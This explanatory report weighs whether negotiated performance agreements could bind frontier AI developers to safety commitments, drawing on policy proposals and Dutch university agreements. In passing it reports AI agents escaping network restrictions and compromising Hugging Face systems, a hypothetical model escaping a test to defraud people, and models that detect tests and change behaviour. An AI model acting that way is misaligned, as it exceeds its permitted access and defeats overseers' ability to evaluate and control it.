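# Could negotiated performance agreements between regulators and AI developers produce real safety commitments?

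## What a performance agreement is and how it differs from a law or a pledge

A performance agreement is a negotiated document in which an organisation promises a public authority stated results, usually with a consequence attached. Education ministries sign them with universities, governments with the railways and power companies they own, and ministers with the heads of public agencies. They are also called performance contracts or contract plans. Since 2023 governments have collected similar promises from the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, for example about how they test new models for dangerous abilities. Most of these newer promises carry no penalty. More than fifty years of agreements with other organisations provide some evidence on whether an agreement with an AI company could carry one, and whether the company would then behave differently.

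### How the parties make one

In a hypothetical example, 60% of a college's students complete their degrees. The education ministry, which pays the college €40 million a year, first asks it to raise this to 70%. The college's managers reply that 62% is realistic because many of their students have jobs. The two sides agree on 66% in four years, and the ministry makes 5% of the grant, €2 million a year, depend on the result.

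The completion rate here is the indicator, the quantity or fact by which the parties will judge the promise. The target is the value the indicator must reach by a stated date, here 66% at the end of year four. The sanction is what the organisation loses if it misses the target or breaks the promise, here €2 million.

Many details remain to be settled, starting with what counts as completing a degree. The Dutch education ministry made a real agreement of this kind with the country's universities, and *Improving study success and diversity in Dutch higher education using performance agreements* (Jongbloed, Kaiser and Westerheijden, 2019) gives the definition it used. The completion rate was the share of full-time bachelor's students re-enrolling at the same university after their first year who earned a degree there within the standard time plus one year. Suppose that 1,000 students enter the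 invented college, 800 return for a second year and 480 of those graduate in time. The completion rate is 60% by the Dutch definition, but 48% if everyone who entered is counted. To reach the target under the Dutch definition, the college needs 528 of the 800 returning students to graduate in time, and the 200 who left in the first year are not counted.

Timing matters as much as the definition. If the degree takes three years, students who arrive in the autumn after the signing have until the end of year four to finish. The final figure therefore depends on that one intake, and help that reaches only later students won't affect it.

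A target of 66% also doesn't settle how much the ministry withholds if the college reaches 65%. It could withhold the whole €2 million, or only a sixth, about €333,000, because the college has covered five of the six percentage points. The last point is worth €2 million to the college under the first rule, but no more than any other point under the second.

The parties then agree on reporting (the college publishes its figures every autumn, and an outside auditor checks them) and on a rule for changing the terms. If the ministry cuts student grants in year two and more students drop out, the college will want to renegotiate the target. The ministry will want assurance that the college cannot do so whenever its figures are poor.

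The authority also makes promises. It typically offers managers more freedom over staff and spending in exchange for results, and agrees to pay a set amount. Economists use the term "government commitment" for the authority's ability to keep its side of the bargain, including carrying out a sanction it threatened. For example, a minister may find it harder to take €2 million from a college in a marginal constituency than they expected when they signed the agreement.

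The ministry is also at a disadvantage because the college knows far better than any official whether 62% or 70% is within reach. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that the organisation knows more than the authority about what it can do and what it has done. It even affects who drafts the agreement. *Performance Contracting* (Lidbury and Petrie, 1999), a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew on nine national cases. In most of them, the ministry wrote the first draft when the system was new. Later the agency tended to write it, because it had the most information and often more resources.

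For 2013 to 2016, the Dutch education ministry tied 7% of the teaching part of each institution's core grant to its performance agreement. Each institution set its own targets on the same seven required indicators and added other goals, such as new programmes or research centres. Five independent experts followed progress and advised the minister at the end on whether each institution had met its goals. Institutions that fell short risked losing part of their grant in later years. Jongbloed and his co-authors contrast this with an ordinary funding formula, which pays every university by the same rule for degrees it has already awarded. An agreement sets goals for future performance, and its terms differ from one university to the next.

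### Five questions, and four other ways to get a promise

Five questions bring out what any such document amounts to:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What does it measure?
3. Who checks?
4. What does the organisation lose if it fails?
5. Who may change the terms?

For the college, the answers to the five questions are the college and the ministry, the completion rate, an outside auditor, up to €2 million a year, and both parties together. A public authority that wants an organisation to behave in a certain way can also pass a statute, require a licence, go to court for an order, or rely on a unilateral pledge, which the organisation writes and publishes by itself. The answers to the five questions are different for each of these.

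A statute applies to everyone who falls within its wording, including firms that lobbied against it. A licence applies to anyone who wants to carry on a licensed activity, such as running a nuclear reactor, because doing so without one is illegal. A court order applies to the parties in a particular case. A performance agreement applies only to those who choose to sign it, and often is not legally binding even on them. Lidbury and Petrie found that agreements inside government are rarely legally binding, and that some countries had deliberately kept them that way. The Danish and Australian studies both raised the fear that legal contracts would lead to disputes over fine print. In Belgium, by contrast, federal performance contracts fell under private law, which lets one party dissolve a contract when the other defaults. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that public services must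 continue.

Measures tend to get more specific as the number of parties shrinks. Lawmakers must write rules that fit every firm, so they often set general duties or minimum standards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for AI companies' safety plans and incident reporting. A judge can order a company to do or stop doing something specific, normally because of something it has already done. An agreement can be that specific before anything has gone wrong, which is a large part of its appeal. Whoever makes a pledge chooses the measure or leaves it out.

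A licence differs from the other instruments because an applicant must satisfy the regulator before starting, so doubt counts against the applicant. Under a statute, the regulator usually has to discover and prove a breach, though it may have powers to demand documents. A judge oversees a court order, and the opposing party has good reason to complain about breaches. The parties to a performance agreement choose who checks it, which may be a panel of independent experts, as in the Netherlands, or the ministry reading the organisation's own reports. Journalists, researchers and rivals check a pledge, using whatever the organisation that made it chooses to publish.

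Penalties for failure range from severe to none. A firm that loses its licence has to stop operating, one that defies a court order can be punished for contempt, and one that breaches a statute usually faces a fine. Under a performance agreement, the penalty depends on what the parties wrote, and many wrote little. Norwegian ministries attached virtually no rewards or sanctions to the letters that set their agencies' goals, while in New Zealand a chief executive who fell short could be refused a new employment contract. Participants at the OECD's expert meeting pointed out that stronger rewards and penalties require more detailed text, since otherwise the parties spend their time arguing over who qualifies. Someone who breaks a pledge loses reputation, and perhaps customers.

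These instruments differ in who can change their terms and how easily. A legislature amends a statute, in public and usually slowly. A regulator can vary a licence within the limits of the law behind it, and a judge can vary an order. Whoever makes a pledge can rewrite it overnight. Changing an agreement should require both parties' consent, but in practice that depends on the balance of power. At any time, a British minister could change or revoke an agency's founding document, and a Danish minister could end an agency's contract.

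These forms can overlap. In a consent decree, for example, the parties negotiate a settlement and a judge then issues it as an enforceable order. A binding agreement is a negotiated agreement whose terms a court or regulator can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no court or regulator can enforce as such, even if the company's chief executive signed it alongside a president.

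### Where the form came from

France began using periodic negotiated agreements to steer its public enterprises in 1969, and governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America, including those of Senegal and the Gambia, later adopted the idea. Governments owned large companies that lost money, could not or would not sell them, and hoped that written goals would impose some of the discipline that a demanding owner would. Nellis (1988), in *Contract plans and public enterprise performance*, estimated that roughly 100 public enterprises in developing countries had such plans. Shirley (1996), in *Enterprise Contracts*, reporting a World Bank study, counted more than 550 performance contracts in 32 developing countries and over 100,000 more in China.

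From the 1980s the form spread into government itself. Reformers in several wealthy countries wanted to free managers from detailed rules about staff and spending and judge them by results, and written agreements were a convenient way to specify those results. Britain moved services into Next Steps agencies, each with a framework document. New Zealand went furthest, with ministers negotiating the quantity, quality and cost of what their departments would supply, including policy advice. By 1999 Lidbury and Petrie had sorted the agreements in OECD countries into seven broad types. Countries including Austria, Finland, Germany and Ireland have also signed agreements with their universities.

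Shirley's study also covered contracts with private firms, which are more relevant to AI. In 49 countries governments had hired private managers to run state enterprises, and in others they had sold a telephone monopoly and then regulated its owners by contract. Shirley judged all of these arrangements by how well they handled three problems: information, rewards and penalties, and commitment. The government's power over the other party varies, however. A ministry can cut a college's grant, and a government can dismiss the head of a company it owns. AI developers are private companies that governments buy from but mostly neither own nor fund, so a sanction has to come from somewhere else, such as a law, a court or a decision to stop buying.

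### How the idea reached AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones. Their models may also help people do harm, such as attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. A developer may not know what a new model can do until after building and testing it.

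Many of these companies have therefore published a safety framework, a document that describes which model capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if necessary until they are.

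G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, makes unusually concrete commitments in its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces. G42 links each capability threshold to required levels of security and of safeguards for released products, and says that both must be ready before a model reaches the threshold. If the safeguards are not good enough, G42 must restrict the model's deployment. If security is not good enough, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. Meta's framework is simpler. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company does not release a model whose risk it rates high, and stops developing one whose risk it rates critical.

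Unlike the college's agreement, an if-then commitment has no date. The college must reach its 66% at the end of year four whatever happens, while a developer has no obligation until a model crosses the threshold, and the developer normally runs the test that shows whether it has. The developer also wrote the threshold and can rewrite it. By the five questions, a safety framework is a detailed pledge, and it could become an agreement only if some authority had a say in the terms.

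Governments have sought a say through negotiation for several reasons. One is uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. Another is that the companies hold most of the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also report that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. A company can use what it knows when it makes a promise, without an official having to learn it first. This is the same information asymmetry as in the college's case, and it brings the same danger of soft terms.

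The third reason, at least in the United States, is that legislation has been hard to pass. In July 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced promises from seven companies and said the Biden administration would pursue a bipartisan law. No such law had passed by September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump opposed new legislation. Trump also told reporters that the models were so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. The signatories did say that it might make sense over time to turn their steps into law, in a passage quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord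 on super intelligence* (2026).

Sixteen developers signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some developers have signed agreements that let government institutes test their models. California's attorney general negotiated terms with OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. That year, the European Union also published a code of practice that companies may sign to help them comply with its AI Act.

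| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it measures | Who checks | What failure costs | Who may change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies, by their word | Testing, security and public reporting | No named body | Reputation | Each company |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen developers, by their word | Publishing and following a safety framework | No named body | Reputation | Each developer, for its own framework |
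| Government testing agreements | Developers that choose to sign | Access to models for tests | Government testers | Reputation | Developer and government together |
| California agreement with OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | Duties of governance and safety oversight | State attorney general | Possible legal action | Not OpenAI alone |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | Documentation, risk assessment, incident reports | The EU's AI Office | An easier way to show compliance; the AI Act still applies | EU authorities, after review |
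| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies, "morally" | Four layers of controls and audits | Company staff, an outside auditor, a board committee | Reputation | No stated rule |

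## Three views on whether agreements can bind AI developers

Under four of the six arrangements in the table above, a company that breaks its word suffers only damage to its reputation. Some people think that penalty is appropriate, at least for now. Others would keep negotiated agreements but require a clause that lets an outsider halt a company's work. A third group wants legislatures to impose the duties, because they doubt that companies this powerful will sign anything very burdensome.

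The three views overlap because almost everyone in the debate wants some law. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and an opponent of new regulation, wants companies to pay for the harm their products do. The most detailed plan for private oversight can't start without a statute. People mainly disagree about whether the law should punish harm afterwards, reward companies that accept oversight, or require particular conduct before anything goes wrong.

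### The case for voluntary commitments

AI changes faster than legislators work. Duball reports that after six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that progress in the technology had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete. The task force had published them less than two years before. If Congress had enacted them, companies would now be following rules that the Speaker considers out of date.

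Ball (2025) gives a more specific example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Many AI rules apply only to models above a threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power used in training. Developers then found that an additional stage of training could make a model much better at reasoning. Ball points out that many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models, even though they were clearly among the most advanced in the world.

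Supporters also argue that the companies know their models best. Trump's remark that outsiders would struggle to get into the models implies that only the companies can check them properly. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord leaves companies room to innovate, including by finding better ways to make models safe. A law that prescribed today's tests could hinder that work.

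Delay is another concern. On the day of the signing, Trump said, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that there is no second place in the race with China. Anyone who accepts that view will see every month of government review as a loss. A company checking its own model takes only as long as it thinks necessary, but critics worry about that too.

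Few supporters present the accord as a complete solution. "This is a start," said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but cautioned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were very enthusiastic about the hands-off approach, in which they have an obvious interest.

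Without a regulator watching them, AI companies need another reason to keep their promises. For Sacks, that reason is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product hurts someone. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers liability to an approval regime and told the two companies to stop asking for anything in return for slowing down. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the wider alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic."

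Liability is attractive because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and can use what it knows about its own models to find the cheapest way. Officials don't have to understand the model in advance. The European Union is about to try a strict version, under which a producer can owe compensation even if it took care. Constantin gives 9 December 2026 as the starting date.

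American companies face a vaguer legal threat. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm caused by chatbots, according to Duball. A company can't weigh the cost of a precaution against a lawsuit whose size and legal basis nobody knows.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball shares the distrust of a central regulator but thinks lawsuits are the wrong way to deal with customers who misuse AI, so he proposes a scheme that falls between a voluntary pledge and a regulation.

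The case against a central regulator begins with public choice economics, which studies officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with interests of their own. Regulators of a complicated technology tend to defer to the firms that understand it. Ball worries at least as much about the influence of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, which all stand to lose business to AI. A single agency with power over the best models would give them one place to lobby. For example, they might ask it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open.

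Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American controls on exports of advanced chips, has often had support from both parties but still lacks money and modern computers. Companies might also withhold sensitive information from an agency that could later use it against them.

Lawsuits over misuse have different problems. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will become similar infrastructure. Courts usually ask whether a manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the harm, but people use intelligence for everything, so it is hard to name a misuse that an AI developer could not have foreseen. Judges and juries without expertise would also set the first safety standards, in whichever case reached them first.

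Under Ball's alternative, a legislature creates a commission. Some of its members are heads of expert agencies, and Congress and the president appoint the others. The commission licenses private bodies that have the technical and legal skill to oversee developers and can show they are independent of the industry. A developer may then choose one of these bodies, meet its published safety and security standards, and undergo an annual audit.

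In return the developer gets a safe harbour from tort, the area of law under which people sue for injuries and losses. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to defraud 10,000 people. The victims can sue the criminal but not the developer. If an uncertified company had built the model, they could also try to persuade a court that it had been careless. The safe harbour does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model.

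That last exclusion has since become important. Ball's 2025 example of it was a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people on the internet. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal training and tests, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident. Ball's certificate would not have blocked that suit. But the private body might have made the incident less likely, because Ball wants it to oversee the whole company, including its internal processes, and not only the models it releases.

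Under the scheme, a private body can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can revoke the licence of a private body that neglects its work. Every developer certified by that body then loses protection at once. Ball includes this rule because developers might otherwise all choose the most lenient body. The rule gives them a reason to avoid a lax body from the start, since a disaster caused by one developer it certified would end protection for the others too.

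This is close to a performance agreement with a penalty. The developer signs by choice, an outsider checks its performance, and a developer that fails loses a valuable legal privilege. But if courts rarely hold developers liable for what customers do, the privilege is worth little and a company loses little by staying out. Ball accepts that a weaker version might deter some companies from signing. It could cover only incidents with less than $500 million of property damage, or only presume that the developer had taken reasonable care until someone proved otherwise.

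The collective penalty also has a drawback, because to punish a lax overseer the commission would have to strip protection from companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct, but even then officials might well put off using it.

### A contract that lets an outsider say no

In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), three researchers named Rosenbacke and Martin McKee of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine argue that the existing promises lack one clause. They start from what the companies said in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must slow how fast it improves its most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. But neither company can slow the others, and one that pauses alone may lose years of work and its place among the leading developers without making the world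 safer.

Financial commitments add to the same pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, many of them lasting years. A company can therefore make a promise sincerely and still find it too expensive to keep. Pledges do nothing to relieve this pressure, because each company can still leave when a rival gains ground.

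The remedy has three steps. The first is publication, which a company can do next week without anyone's consent. The company names the person responsible for each major decision and the person who can overrule them. For each new generation of models, it publishes how long the models took to build and how long an independent team took to check them. It also states in advance which checks must be complete before it moves to the next stage. None of this reveals what the models can do, so the first company to publish gives rivals little useful information.

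Rosenbacke and colleagues expect many fluent but empty replies, so they set a minimum for an answer. It must include a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or else honestly state that nobody has used or tested one.

The second step is a contract. An independent team works inside each company with the same access as an employee. Its pay comes from a pooled fund to which all the participating companies contribute, so that no company pays its own supervisors. If the team finds a problem, it goes first to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body outside, with a time limit at each stage. At the top, someone who does not report to the chief executive can halt any action on a short published list. The suggested list is:

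- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

Anthropic has already promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but say that an evaluator with only this access is an auditor rather than a supervisor. A bank supervisor is not paid by the bank and can question it, warn it, give it orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who can only inspect and publish has none of these powers. Since Anthropic would have to write the access into a contract anyway, adding a power to stop would not require a new law.

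A company that accepted such a clause alone would be back in the trap Amodei described. The halts on training and release would therefore take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, much as a treaty comes into force after enough countries ratify it.

The third step is a statute, with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is needed because companies can escape a contract altogether by refusing to sign, and even for those that sign, a contract "binds least when it matters most". A company facing a halt that could set its work back by years can withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to another country. The researchers want the contract to specify what happens in each case, and they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision before dealing with a company. Even so, they expect these measures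 to bind only willing companies, and see the contract as a way to build expertise while legislators write the law.

Rosenbacke and colleagues' best argument that contracts can come before law is historical. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks that settled payments among themselves, examined its members when rumours spread about them. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Statute later took over this "supervision by agreement among the supervised", as they call it. They argue that supervision starts with contracts but needs law to last.

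The comparison is useful partly because it shows what AI developers lack. A bank that lost its membership lost a service it used every day, and other banks knew why. A run on one bank could also spread to others, so members had a selfish reason to police each other. AI companies share no such service. A developer that left the contract could immediately go on training and selling models unless its cloud provider or insurer acted. Pressure from investors and suppliers would therefore have to replace the threat of losing membership, and nobody has yet shown that they would apply it.

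Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that a company may weaken the contract itself by defining the events that trigger a halt so narrowly that none ever occurs, or by adding exceptions to the supervisors' access until they cover everything important. They judge supervisors' independence by who can fire them and who pays their pensions. Supervisors with real power may also fail to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never took the strongest step available before the bank collapsed in 2023.

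Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. That gives them a commercial interest in the publication step, but not obviously in the supervisors or the statute.

### The case for a statute

The White House accord is the clearest example for critics of negotiation because it names no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International reported in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". He argued that developers make the unsafe decisions while the American people bear the consequences.

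One argument against bargaining at all is that most people who would suffer from an AI accident take no part in the negotiations. The government has to bargain for them, and it also wants other things from the companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments depend on these companies for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. Spending on data centres has also lifted American growth and the stock market.

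A negotiator's strength depends on what happens if the talks fail. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". The companies therefore knew that refusing to sign would bring no new rules. One would then expect them to agree only to terms they already found acceptable, whatever their intentions. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thought the meeting seemed to show a government listening to people's concerns without giving up its view that regulation inhibits innovation.

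Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the accord's independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders. This narrow change shows what critics think the accord lacks. The auditors could do the same work either way, but if only the company receives their report, its directors can do nothing about it and nobody outside will know. An agency could follow up, provided Congress had given it the power to do so.

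The critics mainly disagree with Sacks about whether liability is enough. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, objected that AI executives were warning of catastrophe while seeking an exemption from competition law, and suggested that Congress instead "make them liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, quotes this with approval in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). Marcus objects to people who call for liability and then treat it as an argument against regulation, and says liability is pointless without suitable rules.

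Ball shares some of this reasoning. A court deciding whether a developer was careful needs some idea of what careful developers do. Marcus wants regulation to define that, whereas Ball would leave it to competing private bodies. Safety advocates add that liability laws apply only after the damage, as The News International reports. That is tolerable for a faulty toaster, but a very large accident could cost more than any company owns, in which case the prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer too little reason to take care.

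In the meantime, some safety advocates are suing under existing statutes. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm brought the class action over the Hugging Face incident. According to Duball, they accuse OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud law and argue that it cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If they win, a court will have imposed a duty on OpenAI without any negotiated agreement.

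*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices that use AI, as a working model of an independent enforcer. Manufacturers have to show officials evidence before they sell a device and report problems afterwards. The agency can order label changes, issue recalls or withdraw its authorisation. Rost borrows a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which somebody must be able to see what an organisation does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. The accord provides for some scrutiny and explanation inside each company, but not for consequences from outside.

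Rost's main argument, however, is also a problem for supporters of a statute, because oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate what it oversees. FDA reviewers can still judge most medical AI because each device does one narrow job, and as of early 2025 they had not authorised any that used generative AI. But the most advanced general models can sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour, so even full access may not reveal how they behave in use. An agency would face this problem just as a contractual supervisor would, but it could have the power to refuse a licence when the evidence is unclear.

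Supporters of a statute also have to answer Ball's warning about lobbyists, since the companies that would soften an agreement can try to soften a bill. They need legislators who will act, and Congress has not, though some states have begun to. The News International reports that in September 2026 California became the first to pass a law on audit standards. Unlike Ball's scheme or a contract, a state law can bind a company that would never have signed an agreement.

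### Where the three views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay to accept for more safety. But much of it depends on five factual questions, and there is a good deal of evidence on them from other industries.

1. **Do agreements change behaviour?** Supporters of the accord assume that a public promise leads a company to do something it would not have done otherwise. Yet, as NPR notes, companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before. A fair test has to compare what signatories did with what they would have done without signing, and universities and state enterprises provide the longest record for that.

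2. **Can anyone measure safety without gaming?** Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game the two published figures from the day they matter, and would give the supervisor the raw logs. Ball hopes that competing private bodies will invent better tests, some of them run by AI. If Rost is right, the model itself may distort the result even when the company is honest.

3. **Do the terms last?** For people who worry about obsolete rules, easy revision is an advantage. For their critics it is how a company escapes a promise that has begun to cost something. It matters a great deal whether companies have mostly used revision to improve their commitments or to weaken them.

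4. **Does an agreement need an outside threat?** Sacks relies on lawsuits, and Ball on the wish to avoid them. Rosenbacke and colleagues look to investors and suppliers first and to a statute later. If companies in other industries kept their agreements without any threat of regulation, the case for leaving the accord as it is becomes much stronger.

5. **Do governments use their sanctions?** Supporters of a statute have as much riding on this as anyone. An agency that can halt a training run still needs an official who is willing to do it, against a company whose shares sit in millions of pension accounts and whose rivals will not be stopping.

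## Did performance agreements change how universities behave?

The best-documented test comes from the Netherlands. Between 2012 and 2016, every publicly funded university had a performance agreement and could lose part of its grant by missing its targets. Over that period, completion rates rose sharply at the research universities but fell at the universities of applied sciences, which teach professional degrees such as accounting and teacher training. Both groups had signed the same kind of agreement under the same rules, so something besides the agreements must have affected completion rates.

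### What the ministry and the universities agreed

The scheme grew out of the work of an advisory committee chaired by Cees Veerman, which warned in 2010 that too many Dutch students dropped out or took too long over their degrees and wanted universities to specialise more. In December 2011 the government agreed the outline with the associations representing the two kinds of university. Each institution had until early May 2012 to propose its own targets. According to the Evaluatiecommissie's *Van afvinken naar aanvonken* (2017), the official evaluation, the Council of State objected that the scheme's legal basis was too weak. The government therefore ran it as an experiment, with an end date and a compulsory evaluation.

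According to Jongbloed and colleagues, the 7% of the teaching grant at stake was about €310 million a year, with €135 million for research universities and €175 million for universities of applied sciences. Five of the seven percentage points, roughly €220 million, were conditional. An institution received its share from 2013 to 2016 if the ministry judged its targets ambitious and realistic, and could lose some of it afterwards if it fell short. The other two points, roughly €90 million, were competitive. A review committee scored each institution's plans for specialising, and the ministry gave more money to institutions with better plans.

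Frans van Vught chaired this committee of five independent experts. It published an annual report on the sector's progress. In 2014 it also checked whether each institution had made a proper start on its plans for specialising. Any that had not would have received no competitive money for 2015 and 2016, but all of them passed.

The seven required indicators fell into three groups under the Staatsblad's *Besluit experiment prestatiebekostiging hoger onderwijs* (2012), the decree that created the experiment:

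- quality, for which each institution picked one measure: student satisfaction, the share of students in honours programmes, or the share in programmes that the accreditation agency rated good or excellent
- study success, meaning first-year dropout, first-year switching to another programme, and completion
- teaching conditions, meaning contact hours, teachers' qualifications and overhead costs.

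An institution lost a third of its conditional budget for each group it failed. The invented college with a €40 million grant would have had €2 million at stake, so each failed group would have cost it about €667,000. Its accountant would have had to validate any figures that did not come from a national database.

### What had changed by 2015

Jongbloed and his co-authors focus on completion and first-year dropout, which the people involved regarded as the key indicators. The table shows the average percentages for both, with the starting levels in 2011, the targets the institutions set for 2015, and the results.

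| Group | Completion 2011 | Target | Completion 2015 | Dropout 2011 | Target | Dropout 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research universities (13) | 60.2 | 70.1 | 73.9 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 14.7 |
| of which technical and agricultural (4) | 42.3 | 61.3 | 68.2 | 18.5 | 21.8 | 15.0 |
| Universities of applied sciences (36) | 69.9 | 71.6 | 66.9 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| of which large (8) | 64.3 | 68.1 | 59.8 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.0 |
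| of which arts (7) | 69.2 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 |

The Dutch completion rate leaves out students who quit in their first year, so a university could raise it by driving out weak students early. The research universities' figures don't look like that, because first-year dropout fell as well. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough idea of the whole. In 2011 about 50 of every 100 new students at a research university would have stayed past the first year and finished in time, and in 2015 about 63. At the universities of applied sciences the number went from about 51 to 50. (The two rates describe different intakes, so this is only approximate.)

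Some of the targets were very low. On average the research universities promised a first-year dropout rate slightly worse than the one they started with. The six specialised teacher-training colleges, which are not in the table, promised a completion rate of 76.5% when they already had 78.5%. A university may have good reason to do this, for example if it plans to be stricter with first-year students and expects to lose more of them. But institutions also had a reason to set low targets. In January 2017 officials, university staff and a member of the committee's staff met to look back on the scheme. *Belangrijkste uitkomsten procesevaluatie 'Prestatiebekostiging Hoger Onderwijs'* (van Bergen and van den Bogaard, 2017) reports a point made there, that the ministry judged institutions on their own ambitions, so low ambitions meant low risk.

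The other indicators mostly improved, according to the letter delivering the final judgment of van Vught's committee (Reviewcommissie Hoger Onderwijs en Onderzoek, *Aanbiedingsbrief adviezen eindbeoordeling*, 2016). Three-quarters of the universities of applied sciences had chosen student satisfaction as their measure of quality, and all but one achieved the rise they had aimed for. Almost every full-time bachelor's programme now gave first-year students at least twelve contact hours a week. General overhead staff fell from nearly 23% to 21% of all staff at most research universities.

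The largest increase was in the share of research university lecturers with the basic teaching qualification, which rose from under 20% to almost 72% over the period. Managers can raise that share by sending lecturers on courses, but there are also easier ways, and the committee noted that universities differed widely in how they awarded the certificate and in whether they exempted existing staff. The increase is therefore weak evidence that teaching itself improved.

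Letting each institution set its own target also meant that the combined targets could fall short of a national goal. The universities of applied sciences had agreed nationally that 80% of their lecturers should hold a master's degree or doctorate by 2016. The share rose from 61% to just over 70%, well short of the national target, even though most institutions met or nearly met their own.

The results on specialisation were mixed. Jongbloed and his co-authors measured how evenly each university's new students were spread over its programmes, and how large a share of the national intake those programmes attracted. A university that is specialising should attract a larger share in fewer fields, but most research universities came to spread their students more evenly, and their master's programmes became less distinct from one another. Bachelor's programmes showed a small sign of specialisation,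 as nine of 17 research universities gained students in programmes that already had a large market share. The ministry had tied the competitive money to specialisation, and had paid it mainly for plans.

### Who lost money

In October 2016 the committee delivered 54 verdicts, one for each institution. Only four research universities and three universities of applied sciences had met every target. The committee used its judgment rather than applying the targets mechanically. It considered where each institution had started, how far it had fallen short, what had happened in the meantime and how similar institutions had done, and it interviewed almost all of the institutions. Every research university then passed in all three groups of indicators.

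UKrant, the University of Groningen's newspaper, reported that almost all research universities narrowly missed their dropout targets. That is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, though a few very good results could have improved the averages enough to obscure a number of near misses.

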